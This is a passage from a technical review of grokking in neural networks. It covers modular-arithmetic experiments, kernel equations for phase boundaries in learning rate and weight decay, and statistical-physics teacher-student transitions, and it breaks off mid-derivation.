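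Networks differ in how early they use the symmetry a + b = b + a. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) found that networks under standard training on modular addition did not respect it on their training data until they grokked. But Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers learned it quickly. When they had just fitted the training set for addition modulo 113, they correctly answered 28% of the held-out sums whose reverse was in the training set, but only 0.06% of the other held-out sums. Power and colleagues noticed that operations that give the same answer in either order tend to need less data than similar ones that do not, and networks' use of the symmetry may help explain why.

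Reversed sums make held-out accuracy harder to interpret. If a network trains on a random half of the table, about half of the held-out sums have their reverse in the training set. A network that stores every training answer and ignores the order of the numbers would therefore score about 50% without having learned to add. This is a limited shortcut because it fails on the other held-out sums. A symmetric split removes this advantage, and so does reporting accuracy separately for pairs with neither order in the training set, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did.

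### Signs of grokking without generalization

Tian and colleagues used their failed runs to check whether some reported signs of grokking also appear without it. One is the slingshot, a sudden spike in the training loss. They cite Thilak and colleagues, who found in 2022 that grokking occurs almost only near the onset of slingshots. The runs with the symmetric split had similar spikes but did not generalize, so slingshots are not enough to predict grokking.

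Another sign of the rotation algorithm is that the network's computation concentrates in a few frequencies. Some frequencies also stood out in the symmetric runs, though much less than in a network that had grokked. Tian and colleagues consider this measure misleading for these runs because it indicates slight progress while held-out accuracy shows none. But Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation algorithm forms long before held-out accuracy rises, so the weak concentration could be real progress that was cut short when the runs ended. Longer runs could show whether held-out accuracy eventually rises.

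### Low-loss regions

Tian and colleagues came to the symmetric split through a geometric account of grokking. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A dataset's low-loss region is the set of points where the loss on that dataset is below some threshold, so the training data and the held-out data each have one. A network in both regions has generalized, while one in only the training region has memorized. A network that groks first enters the training region outside the overlap, then reaches the overlap later. It can keep moving because the training loss is still above zero when training accuracy reaches 100%. In one run that grokked, the training loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 after that point.

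In this account, the root cause of grokking is misalignment, meaning that part of the training region lies outside the held-out region. This is close to true by definition, since a network groks only if it first fits the training data while failing on the held-out data. Misalignment also does not explain why the symmetric split prevents grokking, because networks can memorize under either split. Tian and colleagues explain the difference with a separate condition, that the training set must contain enough information about the task.

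They also conjecture that the low-loss region for the full addition table is connected, meaning that a network could move between any two points in it without leaving. In ten trials, they trained two networks independently and found a path between them along which the loss stayed below 0.0015. This shows that solutions found by training are often connected, but it doesn't show that the whole region is connected.

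Nobody can measure the volume of these regions directly, so the researchers used phase diagrams as an indirect test. They replaced addition with a harder task, x to the power y modulo 1997, and varied the learning rate and weight decay. Across successive diagrams, they widened the range of x and y, which started at 0, from 97 values each to 1,997. As the range grew, the memorization cells disappeared and comprehension cells appeared. Tian and colleagues interpret this as the training and held-out regions becoming aligned, because each added example rules out some of the weight settings that only memorize.

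A simpler explanation may be that the networks stopped memorizing because they had far more to memorize and less training time. Between the smallest and largest ranges, the training set grew more than 400-fold, while the number of updates fell from 150,000 to about 62,000. In a second test, Tian and colleagues tried to train networks to do well on the training data and badly on the held-out data. This became harder as the range grew, but at the largest range the networks could hardly fit the training data either. They acknowledge that the trend may reflect networks becoming harder to train in general.

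None of these diagrams had a grokking cell. The researchers think this is because, on such a hard task, a training set informative enough to learn from is already too large for networks to memorize first. So they made the task easier by lowering the modulus to 997, and grokking cells appeared at ranges of 197, 397 and 597 values. This supports the idea that grokking needs a training set large enough to reveal the rule but small enough to memorize.

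The speed of learning could also explain this pattern, without reference to the shape of low-loss regions. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long transformers took to generalize on modular division and how long they took to memorize equally large sets of random labels. Where generalizing was faster, networks generalized without a delay, even if they were large enough to memorize the data. From the trends in these times, they predicted that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

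## Calculating the boundaries in learning rate and weight decay

A run can end in the memorization region of a phase diagram because its settings prevent the network from ever generalizing, or because training stopped too soon. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, by Pracher and colleagues, separates the two cases using equations for how a network's features continue to change after it has fitted its training data. The equations imply that with weak weight decay, the region begins where training ends before the network generalizes, but with strong weight decay, the network may never generalize.

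### Lazy and rich training

Training on one example also changes a network's outputs on others. Suppose the output on example B is too high. One small step of gradient descent on that error changes the output on example A by about

−η × K(A, B) × (error on B),

where η is the learning rate. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table with an entry for every pair of examples. To compute an entry, take the slopes of the two outputs with respect to each weight, multiply them weight by weight, and add up the products. With η = 0.01, K(A, B) = 2 and an error of 0.5, the output on A falls by 0.01.

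In lazy training, the weights move so little that K hardly changes. The network then behaves like a linear model that can reweight its initial features but cannot form new features. In rich training, K changes because the network is learning features.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that grokking is a late switch from lazy to rich training. They trained a two-layer network on a target that depends on the square of one direction in the input. With D input dimensions, the number of examples needed to learn this target grows as D² for a lazy network and roughly as D for a network that learns features. For D = 100, these numbers are 10,000 and 100, ignoring constants. With a number of examples in between, a network that starts lazy can fit its training data but fail on new data until its features change.

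They controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features barely change. Raising α lengthened the delay before generalization and lowering it removed the delay, both on this task and on the modular addition task that Nanda and colleagues studied. Large starting weights also make training lazier, which may be why they help induce grokking on images.

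In another experiment, a small network grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay, while the overall size of its weights grew. This contradicts the idea that grokking always moves a network towards smaller weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that weight size and grokking are often correlated, but that it remains unclear whether one causes the other.

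Kumar and colleagues did not predict how long the switch takes, but they suggested that weight decay speeds it up because it keeps changing the kernel. In their transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. The transformer also departed from lazy behaviour early in training but still generalized late, so the delay is not always the time taken to leave the lazy regime.

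### Why an error remains after fitting

Pracher and colleagues start with networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power D. A network with one hidden layer, no constant terms and neurons that pass on positive inputs and block negative ones has D = 2, so doubling its weights quadruples its output. Training minimizes the squared difference between the outputs and the targets, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others.

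Weight decay shrinks the weights and therefore the outputs. As the outputs fall below their targets, the error pushes them back up. The two effects balance when the outputs are slightly too small, by an amount that depends on the kernel.

The errors on all the training outputs form a long list of numbers. Any such list is a sum of certain patterns, the eigenvectors of the kernel, and training corrects each pattern independently while the kernel stays fixed. The eigenvalue Λⱼ gives the speed at which training corrects pattern j. If yⱼ is the amount of this pattern in the targets and λ is the strength of weight decay, the remaining error in the pattern is

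σⱼ = −[Dλ / (Λⱼ + Dλ)] × yⱼ.

Here λ includes a constant that depends on how the loss averages over the data. If D = 2 and λ = 0.5, a pattern with Λ = 99 keeps an error of 1% of its target, while a pattern with Λ = 1 keeps 50%. The largest relative errors therefore remain in the patterns that the current features represent weakly. Training accuracy can still be 100%, because it only requires the correct answer to have the highest output.

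### How the error changes the features

For modular addition, the useful patterns are waves like those in the rotation algorithm. Pracher and colleagues followed a single wave, with kernel strength Λ, error σ and target amount y. For a network with D = 2, they obtained two coupled equations:

dσ/dt = −(Λ + 2λ)σ − 2λy

dΛ/dt = −aσ − 2λΛ.

The first term in the error equation corrects the error, and does so faster when the kernel is strong. The second term keeps pulling the output below its target. In the kernel equation, σ is negative because the output is too small, so −aσ is positive and the kernel grows in the direction where error remains. The term −2λΛ is the direct effect of weight decay and opposes this growth.

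The number *a* measures how strongly the error changes the kernel. The researchers assume that *a* is positive and changes slowly, and that the wave hardly mixes with other waves. None of these assumptions follows from the structure of the network.

The error settles much faster than the kernel changes, so the two equations reduce to one:

dΛ/dt = 2λ × [ay / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ].

Weight decay both drives the kernel's growth and limits it. Without weight decay, no error would remain and the kernel would stop growing. Because λ multiplies the whole right-hand side, weak decay makes growth slow. The learning rate sets how much of this growth happens in one update. After s updates, progress depends mainly on the "slow time"

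τ = ηλs.

Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the number of updates needed. The constant that depends on how the loss is averaged cancels in the product of the learning rate and the weight decay.

Held-out accuracy can jump even though Λ grows smoothly. The network gets a held-out example right once the correct answer's score exceeds all the others, and many examples may reach that point at about the same Λ. The researchers represent that value of Λ by a single threshold, Λg.

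These equations use the training labels as targets, so a cue that fits those labels could enter them the same way the intended rule does. Crossing Λg indicates the intended rule here only because the researchers chose a wave that belongs to modular addition.

### Four boundaries

A run may simply have too little time. If the wave starts with strength Λ₀, a run of T updates reaches the threshold only if

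ηλT > ½ ∫ (Λ + 2λ) / (ay − Λ² − 2λΛ) dΛ,

where the integral runs from Λ₀ to Λg. When weight decay is weak, the right-hand side is nearly constant, so the border follows η = constant / (λT). Doubling the length of training halves the learning rate needed. A network on the wrong side of this border would still generalize if training continued.

The threshold may also be out of reach. The kernel stops growing when the error's push and the pull of weight decay cancel, at

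Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay).

Suppose ay = 1 and Λg = 0.5. The kernel can grow to 0.99 when λ = 0.01, and the network generalizes, but when λ = 1 the kernel stops at 0.41 and the network never generalizes. The cutoff is λ = 0.75, where the kernel stops growing exactly at Λg. When λ is just below 0.75, the kernel grows very slowly as it approaches Λg, so only a very high learning rate would let the network generalize in time. The time border therefore turns upwards near the cutoff on a map with weight decay along the horizontal axis.

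Weight decay can prevent the network from fitting its training data. The network produces only a share Λ / (Λ + 2λ) of each pattern in the targets. With Λ = 1, this share is 98% when λ = 0.01 but 33% when λ = 1. Pracher and colleagues assume that the network needs some minimum share to get its training examples right, which gives a roughly vertical border at a fixed weight decay.

Finally, a high learning rate makes training unstable. Each update multiplies a pattern's distance from its balance point by

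1 − η(Λ + 2λ).

If η(Λ + 2λ) is 0.5, the distance halves at every update. If it is 2.5, each update overshoots and the distance grows by half. The product must stay below 2 for every pattern, so the pattern with the largest Λ sets the limit. This calculation treats the kernel as fixed, so it only approximates the limit for a network whose features change.

### The maps of networks and transformers

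To test these boundaries, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks without attention, on addition modulo 23. They trained one for each combination of 84 learning rates between 0.1 and 100 and 90 weight decays between 0.000005 and 0.002. Every network had 256 hidden neurons, started from the same weights, and trained on the same 368 examples for 24,000 updates.

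The map had a broad memorization region where ηλ was small and a grokking region where it was larger. The border between them roughly followed η = 0.000109/λ, which corresponds to a slow time of 2.6 after 24,000 updates. At high weight decay, some runs ended in the forgetting phase, including one whose training accuracy reached 95% but ended at 20%. At low weight decay, training became unstable above a learning rate of about 19.

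The researchers also trained 1,890 small transformers on the same data for 60,000 updates, using 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays. Attention and several other parts of a transformer break the scaling property that the derivation requires. The map still had a memorization region at weak decay, a band of grokking, and failures at strong decay or high learning rates. The border of the memorization region roughly followed η = 0.0000169/λ, which corresponds to a slow time of 1.0 at the end of training.

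Among the transformers that eventually grokked, the median slow time when held-out accuracy first reached 80% was 0.92. If a transformer has a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the product is 10⁻⁴ and it should reach 80% after about

0.92 / 10⁻⁴ = 9,200 updates.

If the product of learning rate and weight decay is 10⁻⁵, the transformer should take about 92,000 updates to generalize. Training stops at 60,000, so this transformer appears on the map as memorizing, though it would probably have generalized with about 50% more training. Each of the two grids used only one training limit. Repeating the grid with a longer limit would test this directly, because the border should move in proportion.

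The train-test split affects what the timing measurements mean. The researchers chose the training examples by the difference between the two numbers, and 115 of the 161 held-out sums appear in the training set in reverse order. Ignoring the order of the numbers is therefore enough to get at least 71% of the held-out sums right. The thresholds for grokking (90%) and for timing the transformers (80%) are both higher than this. For the MLPs, however, the researchers plotted when held-out accuracy first passed 10%, which a network could do with this shortcut alone. That plot also follows the predicted scaling, but it is weaker evidence about when the networks learned to add.

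### What the theory predicted and what the researchers fitted

The equations predicted the shapes of the borders and the dependence on ηλ, but the researchers obtained their positions by fitting constants to the maps. For the time border of the MLPs, they fitted the initial strength, the threshold, the product ay and an overall speed to 53 points on the observed border.

The fitted speed implies that the threshold takes about 25 times longer to reach than in the equations for a single wave. The fitted initial strength is 0.9282 and the fitted threshold is 0.9285. Taken literally, these values would mean that the kernel barely changes between memorization and generalization, which would undercut the explanation. The researchers treat these numbers as effective constants rather than measurements of the kernel, and say the fit does not determine how much the kernel grows.

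The same constants also give the weight decay above which the threshold cannot be reached, with no further fitting. The calculated cutoff is 0.0007, which is also the upper end of the range used for fitting, so this is a weak test of the cutoff. The researchers set the boundaries for failure to fit and for instability separately, by matching them to the observed outcomes.

The predicted slope is approximately right. As weight decay increased tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, the learning rate needed for grokking fell about 15-fold, compared with tenfold under the simple inverse law and eightfold on the fitted curve. Kataria's runs depart further from the law. Raising either the learning rate or weight decay shortened the time to generalize by less than the theory predicts. For now, someone with a new task would have to train some networks before using the equations to draw its phase diagram.

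### The same timing without feature learning

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ) in ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalizing large weights. The features in this model are fixed, so a delay with this scaling does not show that a network is learning features.

Suppose the model has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples. The examples constrain the weights in at most 100 directions. The random starting weights in the other 900 directions don't affect predictions on the training data, but they worsen predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay shrinks them, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each update. The model therefore fits its training data quickly but generalizes much later, if it has enough data to learn the rule.

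For normally distributed inputs and starting weights of variance 1, their formula gives a minimum time for the error on new data to fall to 0.01. With η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, it is

ln(900 / 80) / (2.02 × 0.0001) ≈ 12,000 updates.

With λ = 0.00001, it is 120,000. The bound on the time to fit the training data does not depend on weight decay, so weaker decay lengthens the gap between fitting and generalizing. In experiments with a nonlinear two-layer network, Xu and colleagues found that the delay depended on the training settings in a similar way.

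Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the exact rate for linear models trained with momentum, in which each update carries over a fraction β of the previous one. If momentum also accumulates the effect of weight decay, the delay is approximately

[(1 − β) / (ηλ)] × ln(initial size / final size),

where the sizes are those of the weights that affect only new data. If the software applies weight decay separately, the factor (1 − β) disappears. With β = 0.9, the delay is then ten times longer at the same learning rate and weight decay. Two runs with the same coordinates on a phase diagram could therefore land in different regions because of how the software implements weight decay. Kim confirmed this difference in a linear model but did not test it in a nonlinear network.

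Kim tested the main formula on a nonlinear network learning addition modulo 17, with 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time this took was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). But the weights that should have controlled the delay, calculated from the network's features at update 2,000, shrank several times more slowly than the test loss fell. Kim attributes this to changing features. The timing formula assumes fixed features but worked in a network whose features probably changed, so the timing doesn't show whether a network learned with fixed or changing features.

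Measuring the kernel is more informative. Pracher and colleagues measured it in an MLP learning addition modulo 97. Wave patterns in the kernel grew clearer between updates 3,000 and 20,000, even though training accuracy was near its maximum for much of that time. This shows that features kept developing after the network had fitted its data, which cannot happen in ridge regression.

Another experiment changed the kernel directly. It used 40 pairs of networks, with the same data and starting weights within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of an already trained network. These networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Better features early in training therefore shortened the delay, even though the penalty was later removed. However,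 the trained network's kernel contains information about the task, so the experiment does not show that leftover error normally produces such features.

Xu and colleagues consider it an open problem to prove rigorously that a switch from lazy to rich training produces grokking. Pracher and colleagues come closer to a proof, but their theorems cover only a network with a fixed kernel and the simplified pair of equations. Reducing a real network to that pair still depends on their assumptions about *a* and about a single wave.

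### Several rules in one network

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) trained transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, varying the weight decay at a learning rate of 0.001. These runs used a different loss function and optimizer from those Pracher and colleagues assume, so they test whether the scaling holds more widely. The table gives the number of updates before accuracy on held-out additions reached 90%, averaged over three runs, and the corresponding slow time.

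| Weight decay | Updates to 90% on addition | Slow time ηλs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |
| 0 | not reached | – |

Between weight decays of 0.1 and 0.5, the number of updates needed to generalize changes sixfold, but the slow time stays between 8 and 10. At 1.0, generalization takes longer than this pattern implies. Yongzhong Xu divides the runs into a fast and a slow regime, with a possible critical weight decay near 0.3, partly because the curvature of the loss changes there. The generalization times alone are little evidence of a transition, since they mostly scale as 1/λ with no break at 0.3.

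Without weight decay, none of the networks generalized within the training limit. But Kumar and colleagues' network generalized without it, so a slow time based on weight decay cannot describe all cases.

Adding a third task, x² + y², showed that one network can be on different sides of a boundary for different tasks. In one run with a weight decay of 1.0, the network reached 90% accuracy on held-out multiplications after 17,900 updates, on sums of squares after 24,800 and on additions after 30,500. If training had stopped at 20,000 updates, the network would have counted as generalizing on multiplication and memorizing on the other two tasks.

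## Sudden transitions in teacher-student models

The equations of Pracher and colleagues describe how a network changes during training. An older approach from statistical physics leaves out time and instead counts the weight settings that fit the training data, then calculates how well they do on new examples. In some teacher-student models, this performance jumps from poor to perfect as the number of training examples grows. Györgyi and other physicists calculated such a jump around 1990 for one of the simplest networks.

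### Counting the students that fit the data

A perceptron multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the total is positive and no otherwise. In the binary version every weight is +1 or −1, so there are 2^d possible students, one of which has the same weights as the teacher. The overlap R is the share of weights on which a student and the teacher agree, minus the share on which they disagree. R is 1 for a student that has learned the rule and 0 for one with half its weights wrong.

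If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, a student with overlap R gets a fraction arccos(R)/π of new inputs wrong. A student with 85% of its weights right has R = 0.7 and gets 25% of new inputs wrong.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, derive the jump by setting the number of students at each overlap against their chance of fitting the data. If p = (1 − R)/2 is the share of wrong weights, the number of students is about exp(d × H), where

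H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H is the entropy per weight. It is largest at R = 0, because there are far more ways to get half the weights wrong than to get a few wrong.

With α examples per weight, the training set has αd examples. A student with overlap R fits all of them with probability (1 − arccos(R)/π) to the power αd. Multiplying this by the number of students gives the average number that fit the data, which is about exp(d × G), where

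G(R) = H + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

Where G is positive, the number of students that fit grows exponentially with d. Where G is negative, it shrinks towards zero.

| Overlap R | Weights right | Error on new inputs | G with 1.2 examples per weight | G with 1.5 examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.139 | −0.347 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33% | +0.076 | −0.046 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 25% | +0.072 | −0.015 |
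| 0.9 | 95% | 14% | +0.013 | −0.034 |
| 0.98 | 99% | 6% | −0.023 | −0.043 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At 1.2 examples per weight, about e⁷² students near R = 0.7 fit the data in a network with 1,000 weights. The teacher also fits, but a student chosen at random from those that fit will almost certainly be a poor one. At 1.5 examples per weight, G is negative everywhere except at R = 1, so only the teacher fits the data.

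The jump happens because G dips below zero just before R = 1. Suppose a student has one wrong weight out of 10,000. Its error is 0.64%, so with one training example per weight it should get about 64 examples wrong, and its chance of fitting them all is about e⁻⁶⁴. There are only 10,000 such students, or about e⁹, so the expected number that fit every example is close to zero. Near-perfect students are too few for any to be likely to fit, but there are so many students with 15% of their weights wrong that some fit by luck.

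As α grows, the range of overlaps where G is positive shrinks, then disappears at α ≈ 1.448. The last students ruled out have an overlap of about 0.70. The worst error among students that fit the data therefore jumps from about 25% to zero. In phase-transition terms, −G has one valley at R = 1 and another at a lower overlap, and adding data raises the second valley above the first.

Standard bounds in learning theory do not capture this jump. Haussler and colleagues point out that these bounds predict an error that falls smoothly in proportion to d divided by the number of examples. The bounds guarantee perfect learning only after a number of examples proportional to d^1.5. For 10,000 weights, that is about a million examples, ignoring constants, compared with 14,480.

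Whether the change is sudden can also depend on the teacher's rule, even when the students and inputs stay the same. Haussler and colleagues consider students that answer yes only if every bit in a chosen set is 1. If the teacher always answers yes, any student that checks at least one bit is wrong on at least half of all inputs, so no student has an error rate between zero and one half. With N bits, learning is complete after about log₂ N examples, or ten for 1,000 bits. If the teacher always answers no, a student that checks ten bits is wrong on only one input in 1,024, and the error falls gradually.

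### Average and typical training sets

Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, put the threshold of this calculation at 1.44797 examples per weight. They proved that above this threshold, the expected number of wrong students that fit the data shrinks to zero, so for nearly every training set only the teacher fits. This improved on Baum and Lyuu's earlier proof, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, which needed 2.0821 examples per weight.

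Below 1.448 the expected number of wrong students is large, but a typical training set may still leave none. If one training set in a million left a billion wrong students and the rest left none, the average would be 1,000 even though almost every training set identified the teacher. Something similar happens in the perceptron because students with similar weights tend to fit the same training sets, so an unusually uninformative training set leaves a huge number of them.

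The replica method corrects for this by averaging the logarithm of the number of students that fit, over all the random training sets that could have been drawn. A rare training set with a billion survivors adds a billion to an ordinary average but only about 21 to an average of logarithms, so the result describes a typical training set. Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate directly, so physicists use the identity

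ln Z = limit of (Zᵏ − 1)/k as k goes to 0,

where Z is the number of students that fit. When k is a whole number, Zᵏ counts groups of k students that all fit the same training set. These are the replicas. Physicists average Zᵏ over training sets for whole numbers k, then extend the resulting formula down to k = 0.

The replica method puts the threshold at about 1.245 examples per weight. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit the data below that value, and typically only the teacher does above it. The threshold from the simpler calculation is therefore about 16% too high. At 1.35 examples per weight, which lies between the two thresholds, and d = 1,000, the number of wrong students that fit, averaged over training sets, is over a trillion, even though none fit a typical training set.

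Haussler and colleagues avoided the replica method because nobody had justified the extension to k = 0. They noted, however, that its answer agreed with computer searches through all possible students with up to 32 weights. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) gave a rigorous treatment and found the jump at about 1.249, close to the older prediction.

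In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) found that the simpler averaging works very well when some student can reproduce the teacher exactly, but generally gets the shape of the learning curve wrong when no student can. This is a serious limitation for real tasks, where nobody knows whether a network can represent the intended rule exactly.

### Students that stay stuck

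Noise in training gives the diagram a second axis. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes students trained with a large amount of noise, measured by a temperature T. The most likely overlap is the one that minimizes

f(R) = α × arccos(R)/π − T × H.

The first term favours students that make few errors, and the second favours overlaps that many students share. The teacher (R = 1) has f = 0. Some other overlap has a lower f as long as α/T is below about 1.70, so the preferred solution jumps to R = 1 at that threshold. Because the threshold is a fixed ratio of data to noise, doubling the noise T doubles the amount of data α needed to reach it.

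The poor solution persists past the jump, because the formula still has a second valley at R < 1 until α/T reaches about 2.08. Between 1.70 and 2.08, a student that starts far from the teacher can stay in that valley for a very long time, so a border measured by training networks could lie well beyond the calculated one. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, similarly found that perfect generalization coexists with a long-lived poor state for intermediate amounts of data.

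Even without noise, having enough data to identify the teacher does not guarantee that an efficient algorithm can find it. No weight settings close to the teacher's also fit the data, so a search that changes a few weights at a time gives no indication that it is close. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* left open whether any efficient algorithm can find the teacher just above the threshold, since the best one it analysed needs more data.

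The jump also depends on discrete weights. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that when weights vary continuously and the training error changes smoothly with them, the error on new inputs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Ordinary networks have continuous weights, so the binary perceptron alone gives little reason to expect sudden transitions in them.

### A transition in a two-layer network

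Rubin and colleagues found a first-order transition in a network with continuous weights and one hidden layer. The teacher in their first model depends on a single direction w* in the input. If z is the position of an input along that direction, the target is

y = z − 0.3 × (z³ − 3z).

The first term is linear and easy to learn. The second is cubic, and its exact form makes it uncorrelated with the linear term, so a network can learn z perfectly and still learn nothing about the cubic term.

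The student has N hidden neurons, each with its own weight vector. The order parameter Φ is the overlap of one neuron's weight vector with w*. It is 0 for a neuron that ignores the teacher's direction and about +1 or −1 for one that has found it. The researchers train with weight decay and random noise for long enough that the weights settle into a stable distribution. They then calculate the probability of each value of Φ, which has the form exp(−d × S(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs. With the strength of weight decay they used,

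S(Φ) = Φ² − (2u/π) × A × (b − 2cA)², where A = Φ²/(2 + 2Φ²).

The term Φ² is the cost of a large weight under weight decay. The other term is the benefit of reducing the network's remaining error, where b and c are the amounts of the linear and cubic parts that the network has yet to learn. The number u, which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction, combines the training settings:

u = n² × σₐ² / (σ⁴ × d × N).

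Here n is the number of examples, σ² is the strength of the noise and σₐ² sets the typical size of the output weights. Doubling n has the same effect on u as halving σ².

The cubic part makes the transition sudden. If c were zero, the benefit per unit of Φ² would be greatest for small overlaps, so neurons would drift away from Φ = 0 gradually as u increased. With c = −0.3, the bracket grows with the overlap, because a neuron that points strongly along w* helps fit both parts of the target. This creates separate valleys away from zero. When u reaches about 30.2, these valleys become as deep as the one at zero, and neurons can jump into them.

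### The mixed phase

In this network, only some neurons switch at first, whereas in the binary perceptron the preferred solution changes all at once. Each neuron that switches to the teacher's direction reduces the remaining error, which makes the next switch less beneficial. The two kinds of valley therefore stay equally deep over a range of u, while the share of neurons that have switched rises.

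Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour. At a certain pressure, droplets form, which relieves the pressure and keeps the remaining vapour from condensing immediately. Vapour and liquid coexist until further compression turns all the vapour into liquid.

The network thus has three phases. In the first, every neuron fluctuates around zero overlap with the teacher, but the fluctuations may become larger along the teacher's direction, which lets the network learn much of the linear part. In the second, the mixed phase, a random neuron has some chance of having aligned with the teacher. In the third, all the neurons have aligned with it.

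Accuracy is harder to use as an order parameter in the mixed phase, because a gradual improvement in accuracy does not rule out a first-order transition inside the network. Individual neurons jump, but the network's output is a sum over all of them, so its error can begin to fall without a jump.

Students also align unevenly with their teachers in calculations for other models. Thériault found that in a different type of network, an oversized student aligns only some of its hidden units with the teacher's. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) analysed networks with several layers, whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. As the amount of data increases, alignment in these networks spreads from the early layers to the later ones, and some neurons in a layer align before others. Training can also get stuck in worse solutions that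 the theory predicts, as in the perceptron.

### The experiment with 200 networks

To test the prediction, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks with 700 hidden neurons each on 50 random datasets of 3,000 examples with 150 inputs. This gave 140,000 values of Φ at each noise level. As the noise fell past about σ² = 0.18, the networks began to learn the cubic part, and some neurons appeared near the teacher's direction. Putting σ² = 0.18 and the other settings into the formula for u gives 30.2, which matches the calculated critical value.

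The researchers repeated the experiment at several sizes, changing the width, inputs, data and noise together so that u stayed the same. The change became sharper in larger networks, and the measured distribution of Φ moved closer to the calculated one. Both are signs of a true transition. The agreement was worse near the boundary, as expected in networks of finite size.

The trained networks learned the cubic part from far less data than a network with fixed features would need. An infinitely wide network has fixed features and treats all cubic polynomials of the inputs as equally likely. With 150 inputs, there are more than 500,000 independent cubic polynomials, so it needs about 500,000 examples to find the right one. The trained networks began to find it with 3,000. They could learn the direction w* from the linear part and reuse it for the cubic part, but only because the two parts share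 that direction.

The figure of 500,000 is a theoretical estimate, and Rubin and colleagues did not train a network on that much data. They conjecture that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d in their network, compared with d³ for fixed features.

### The calculation for modular addition

Their second model is a two-layer network that learns addition modulo a prime P. Its order parameter is the strength of a wave in a neuron's weights, like the waves in the rotation algorithm. Before the transition, the network treats (P − 1)² combinations of waves alike, although the target uses only P − 1 of them. If the network stayed in this phase, it would need roughly the whole addition table as training data.

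The researchers solved the equations numerically for P = 401 and 1,000 hidden neurons. The mixed phase began when the noise fell to σ² = 0.227 and ended at 0.175. Across this range, the remaining error shrank from nearly 100% of the target to about 70%. By the end of the mixed phase, all of the neurons had left the valley at zero, but the network still had most of the target to learn, so reaching this boundary does not mean that a network gets the answers right.

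The researchers added an unusual penalty to the calculation, on the sixth power of the wave strengths, to keep the waves from interacting. They report similar results with a more natural penalty, using a further approximation. They used the whole addition table as data, so no sums were held out to test generalization.

### What an equilibrium theory leaves out

Both models describe networks that have trained until their weights settle. The control parameters are the amount of data, the noise and the width, but not training time. Grokking, however, is a delay during training. A network could cross the calculated boundary and still take a very long time to leave the valley at zero, and the theory does not predict how long.

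The calculations also replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. This makes the mathematics tractable but removes the difference between training error and test error, so none of the three phases corresponds to memorization. The phases describe whether neurons have learned the teacher's features, while Liu and colleagues' maps describe a network's performance on two sets of examples.

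Rubin and colleagues tried to connect the transition to delayed generalization by training 50 networks at each of three widths on only 600 examples, using a teacher with a stronger cubic part. Narrowing the networks from 2,800 to 700 neurons raises u fourfold, and new valleys appeared away from Φ = 0 in the narrower networks. At a width of 700, the test loss stayed flat or rose for a long time, then dropped sharply. This shows that delayed generalization can accompany the transition. It is weaker evidence that the transition causes the delay, because Kumar and colleagues explain a delay by late feature learning without any first-order transition.

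### Is grokking a true phase transition?

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether grokking on modular arithmetic becomes sharper as the system grows, as a true transition should. They used the modulus p as the system size and kept the transformer the same, because changing its width would change the learner as well as the problem. The control parameter was the share of the arithmetic table used for training.

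Their order parameter measures how concentrated a network's internal activity is. They fed held-out sums to the network, found the main directions in which its activity varied, and calculated

m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others).

If the top five directions account for half the variance, m is 0, and if they account for 90%, m is about 2.2. Learning the waves concentrates activity in a few directions, which raises m. Learning a simple cue might do the same, so on data with a shortcut, m would need to be paired with a test that distinguishes the two.

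For addition, the researchers trained 50 networks at each of ten training shares for 13 primes between 53 and 251. They then ran a finer sweep near the boundary, with primes up to 397. The rise in m became steeper as p grew. To locate the boundary, they used a quantity that physicists call the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

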